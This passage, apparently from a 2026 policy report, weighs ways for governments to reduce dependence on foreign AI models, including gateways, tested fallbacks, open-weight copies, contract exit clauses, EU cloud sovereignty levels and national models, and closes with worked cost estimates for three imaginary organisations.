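| Planted behaviour | Only after someone discovers it |
| People have already changed their views | No |

A second model is therefore more useful against these harms if staff run it alongside the first, at least on a sample of questions, than if they keep it in reserve. Two American models may disagree on progressive values but share a slant when asked about China in Chinese, so the comparison also needs someone who knows the subject.

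## Ways to keep a foreign model replaceable

A government can make a foreign model easier to replace in several ways, from adding a contract clause to building a national data centre. The costs range from a few days of a lawyer's time to billions of euros.

In July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026). The committee called for action to make sure Britain could not be cut off from key technologies "at the whim" of a foreign government (Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*). It also criticised the British government's idea that influence over partners can replace owning the technology (Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*). The June order supports that criticism, since Britain asked for an exemption and did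 not get one.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the House of Commons that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). But the inquiry studied health, quantum technology and space in detail, not AI. The committee mainly asked the government to define technological sovereignty and identify its dependencies, so the inquiry offers little help in choosing between measures.

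One committee member, Martin Wrigley, had already suggested in March defining sovereign technology as something a foreign power could not switch off (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 10th March 2026* (2026)). A ministry's downloaded copy of Qwen meets that definition, but a national data centre that only runs a hosted American model does not. The definition doesn't cover slanted answers or missed upgrades, but officials can check whether a system meets it.

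### Several suppliers behind one interface

An office can send all its requests through one program, usually called a gateway, which translates them into the format used by the chosen model's maker and passes them on. Staff can then change models by changing a setting instead of rewriting each application. The US State Department had built its chatbot to work with several models, so it could replace Claude within days.

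The gateway is cheap, but keeping several models usable behind it is expensive. An office that spends a day checking a second model on each of 40 automated tasks, four times a year, would need 160 days of an engineer's time, which costs $160,000 at $1,000 a day. The office also has to avoid features that only one maker offers, or accept that the tasks using them will be harder to move.

A gateway protects well against price rises, outages and bankruptcies. It protects less against governments, because a cloud company that offers models from ten makers can still lose permission to serve a country. Ethiopia reduced its exposure to Beijing when it added a Swedish supplier to its two Chinese ones. An office could similarly reduce its exposure to any one government by using models from two countries and running at least one on machines that neither country controls.

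In October 2026 the American start-up Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model that performs about as well as China's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026). A ministry that uses GLM-5.2 now has an American substitute that it can also download.

### A tested fallback

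Even with a gateway, an office can find on the day of a cut-off that its second model gives bad answers. To prevent this, staff can adapt the prompts for the second model in advance, run the office's tests on it and send it a small share of real questions every week. They can also switch off the main model for an afternoon and measure how long recovery takes.

The office has to know where it uses AI before it can do any of this. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) advises companies to list the work that depends on a few providers and estimate how long each task would take to move. Many American agencies could not have produced such a list when they had to remove Claude.

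A fallback also goes out of date, because developers retire old models and staff give the main model new tasks that nobody has tested on the fallback. The office may also have to pay the fallback's supplier to reserve computing capacity in case a whole country switches on the same day. No fallback can fully replace a model that is much better than all its rivals.

### Open weights on the user's own machines

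Storing a copy of an open-weight model costs almost nothing. An office should keep the weights, the software that runs them, the licence and its own fine-tuning data in case the maker withdraws the model from public sites.

Running the copy costs much more. Suppose a server and its staff cost $400,000 a year, while a cloud company charges $1 per million tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers measure use. If each question takes 5,000 tokens, including the documents the model reads, the office's own server becomes cheaper only above 80 million questions a year. GOV.UK Chat received about 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks. A small office might do best to store the weights, rent machines from a domestic company, and buy its own only for work that it cannot interrupt or let a host read.

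A local copy protects against a remote cut-off and keeps questions private, but it doesn't prevent slanted answers or flawed code. The office also needs chips to run it, and these usually come from abroad. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that American export controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

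### Notice and exit clauses

A contract can require the supplier to give notice before it retires a model or raises prices, to return the customer's data in a usable form, and to help with the move. These terms are easier to negotiate before the customer signs. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to leave the health service's data contract with Palantir, and to find or build a British replacement (UKPOL's *MPs Warn Palantir Role in Public Sector Is a Weak Point*). Without the clause, leaving early would probably cost more.

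The European Union's Data Act makes some of these terms compulsory for cloud services. Customers can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. However, the European Commission acknowledges in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that these rules do not create European suppliers for customers to move to.

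No contract can override a government order. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that American law applies to those services. A court case takes weeks or months, but Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. A contract can still require the supplier to warn customers as soon as the law allows and to offer any older model that the order does not cover.

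### Computing capacity at home

The European Commission proposed its measures on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 percent. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes:

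| Level | Main requirements for the cloud provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps its infrastructure and customer data in the EU; if foreign-controlled, guarantees that it does not have to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | Also keeps all operating staff in the EU; if foreign-controlled, protects the service against foreign data demands, sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | Has EU owners and controllers, with exceptions for approved countries |
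| 4 | Has EU owners and controllers, with no exceptions, and controls all its software |

Nearly every cloud company serving a public body would have to reach level 1. Governments would assess which sensitive work, such as defence, policing or energy, needs a higher level. Level 3 would exclude Amazon, Google and Microsoft unless the Commission approved the United States, and it could approve only countries that cannot force cloud companies to disrupt their services. The June order makes it hard for the United States to meet that condition. But none of the requirements that Inside Global Tech lists would exclude American chips, so even a level 4 cloud could depend on Nvidia for new chips.

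Public bodies would also give bidders points for contributing to Europe's technology industry, with a suggested maximum of 15 out of 120. A European bid could therefore win while scoring up to 14 points lower on everything else.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips and €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large computing sites. Most of these are targets for investment, much of it private, rather than money the EU has set aside. Open-source software gets about €0.3 billion a year (€2 billion over seven years), while the EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American technology. Britain has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and £500 million for domestic AI companies.

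American companies offer to supply this capacity themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford HAI studied the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in 2026 and found that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Some are ordinary American clouds with extra controls, such as Microsoft's option for customers to keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. Others use American technology run by a local company, as the French company S3NS does with Google's. The strongest versions run in facilities disconnected from the supplier's network and mostly serve defence and intelligence agencies.

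These products help by keeping records inside the country, and a disconnected system could keep working right after an order to cut off service. But the customer still needs the supplier for updates, and customers that built on Nvidia chips would have to rewrite a lot of code to use a rival's. OpenAI's version gives customers local access to models that they cannot inspect or change. A government could therefore lose the model even if it owned the building and the machines.

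Suppliers can also withdraw for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved a large data-centre project in Britain. Nvidia has led or supported AI data centres in at least 25 countries, and such sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

The Stanford study relies on public announcements and does not measure what it costs a customer to leave. Stanford HAI receives money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors advises Google. Those ties make the study's criticism of the companies more credible.

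### National and regional models

Singapore has shown that a country can have its own language model without training one from scratch. AI Singapore has built versions of the national model, SEA-LION, on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and a Swiss model called Apertus, according to Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The national programme began in December 2023 with S$70 million (about US$51 million), according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The money also pays for a second family of models, MERaLiON.

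SEA-LION has been built on both American and Chinese models since 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a version from late 2025 built on Gemma with Google Cloud's help, while Alibaba's cloud company gave technical support for the Qwen version. A fifth generation, released in November 2026, uses Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to the database LLM Reference's *AI Singapore*. Some reports treated the choice of Qwen in 2025 as a switch from American to Chinese models, including Ho (2026), who in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* described it as SEA-LION swapping Llama for Qwen.

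AI Singapore has changed its mix of suppliers several times while keeping its language data, tests and staff, which took the most local work. Other countries could copy this approach fairly cheaply. It would fail only if American and Chinese companies both stopped publishing strong open models, and even then the existing versions would keep working.

Switzerland went further in September 2025, when its two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Another country could build on all of it without a company's permission. The developers used Nvidia chips and trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen model Singapore used in 2025. A public model like this is most useful as a shared base, which is how Singapore uses it.

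Companies are building regional models too. In October 2026, the Indonesian technology group GoTo released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages, which businesses may also use (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). Zenobia Chan argues in her Straits Times essay *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that the region needs locally relevant, continuously available AI more than it needs the most capable model.

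These programmes do not protect anyone who needs the strongest model. Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". The French AI and Digital Council wants a European frontier model, which would cost far more than Singapore's programme.

### The case against building at home

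A government that buys domestic systems may get worse AI. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts critics of the European law will argue that it could deny armed forces and security agencies the best tools and so weaken the security it is meant to protect. The law's supporters can reply that a weaker system is better than one they cannot trust. Neither argument settles every case, because a weaker model may be fine for sorting letters but dangerous for defending a power grid.

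Protected suppliers may also become uncompetitive. European cloud companies reply that their prices already match those of American companies for comparable services. Tanner and colleagues warn that many governments could waste money on nearly the same data centres and models. Sharing a base model such as Apertus would avoid some of this duplication, but each government would have to accept a model it does not fully control.

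Another risk is that the United States could retaliate against the new law by restricting products that Europe still needs. The Trump administration has criticised European technology rules. Governments may also ignore their own advice. France promotes European alternatives, but its domestic intelligence agency extended its contract with Palantir in December 2025.

The European measures will also arrive late. The German Marshall Fund newsletter *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out that Trump will have left office before many of them are likely to take effect. An office can build a gateway, write tests and store open weights within months, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre. It makes sense to take these steps first and build domestic capacity only for work that these steps cannot protect.

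### Three worked cases

The harm of a cut-off is the sum of the loss while waiting for a substitute, the cost of switching, and the lasting loss from using a worse model. The table calculates this total for three imaginary organisations, assuming that access never returns. The dollar figures are invented, but the times come from real cases. Newer suppliers needed almost three months to get onto the Pentagon's secret networks, and the Pentagon took just over seven months to remove Claude. American government testers estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

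| | Tax office using one hosted model | Ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines | Security agency using the strongest hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Answers the public's questions | Drafts and summarises documents | Finds flaws in important software |
| Loss per month with no model | $4 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Months until a substitute works | 3 to 7 | 0 | 3 |
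| Loss while waiting | $12–28 million | 0 | $30 million |
| One-time switching cost | $6 million | 0 | $2 million |
| Lasting loss | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $30 million |
| **Total harm** | **$20.4–36.4 million** | **$1.2 million** | **$62 million** |
| **Total with a tested fallback** | **$3.9 million** | **Not needed** | **$49.5 million** |

The tax office has a strategic dependency that it can end cheaply. Without a fallback, it should give in to a foreign government's demand for a contract costing an extra $10 million if it puts the chance of a cut-off above a threshold of 27 to 49 percent, depending on how long the move would take. With a fallback, it should refuse. A fallback costing $1.5 million a year pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 5 to 9 percent.

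That result would change if the office dismissed its phone staff, because each month without a model would then cost more. It would also change if both models came from the same country and an order covered them both. But a cut-off as short as June's 18 days would cost the office about $2.4 million even if it simply waited. Nobody knows on the first day how long a cut-off will last, which is another reason to have a fallback ready.

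The ministry is not strategically dependent on the model's maker. If the maker stops publishing new versions, the ministry's copy falls behind, a cost listed in the table as $50,000 a month for two years. The ministry could also switch to another open model whenever it chose.

The ministry would be worse off if it ran the same weights on an American cloud and the US government made the cloud company stop hosting them. Nvidia's data centres take at least 90 days to install, so the ministry might wait three months for its own machines and lose about $7 million, including $1 million for the move. If export controls delayed the chips for a year, it would lose $25 million. For this ministry, the choice of machines matters more than the model's country of origin.

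The security agency has the most serious dependency, and a fallback reduces the harm by only about a fifth. The table assumes that the best open model does 40 percent of the agency's work and catches up after eight months. The 40 percent is a guess based on Kimi K3's results in the July 2026 hacking tests, where it did much better in a simulated network attack than against web browsers. The total harm may be higher than the table shows, because attackers may have newer models by the time the open ones catch up.

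Having two suppliers of equally strong models in different countries would help the agency more than any gateway. A smaller gap between open and closed models would help almost as much. If open models were four months behind instead of eight, the harm with a fallback would fall from $49.5 million to $25.5 million. The agency could also ask the maker to install the model in a sealed facility at home. This would prevent a sudden cut-off, but the maker could refuse and would still control the next version.
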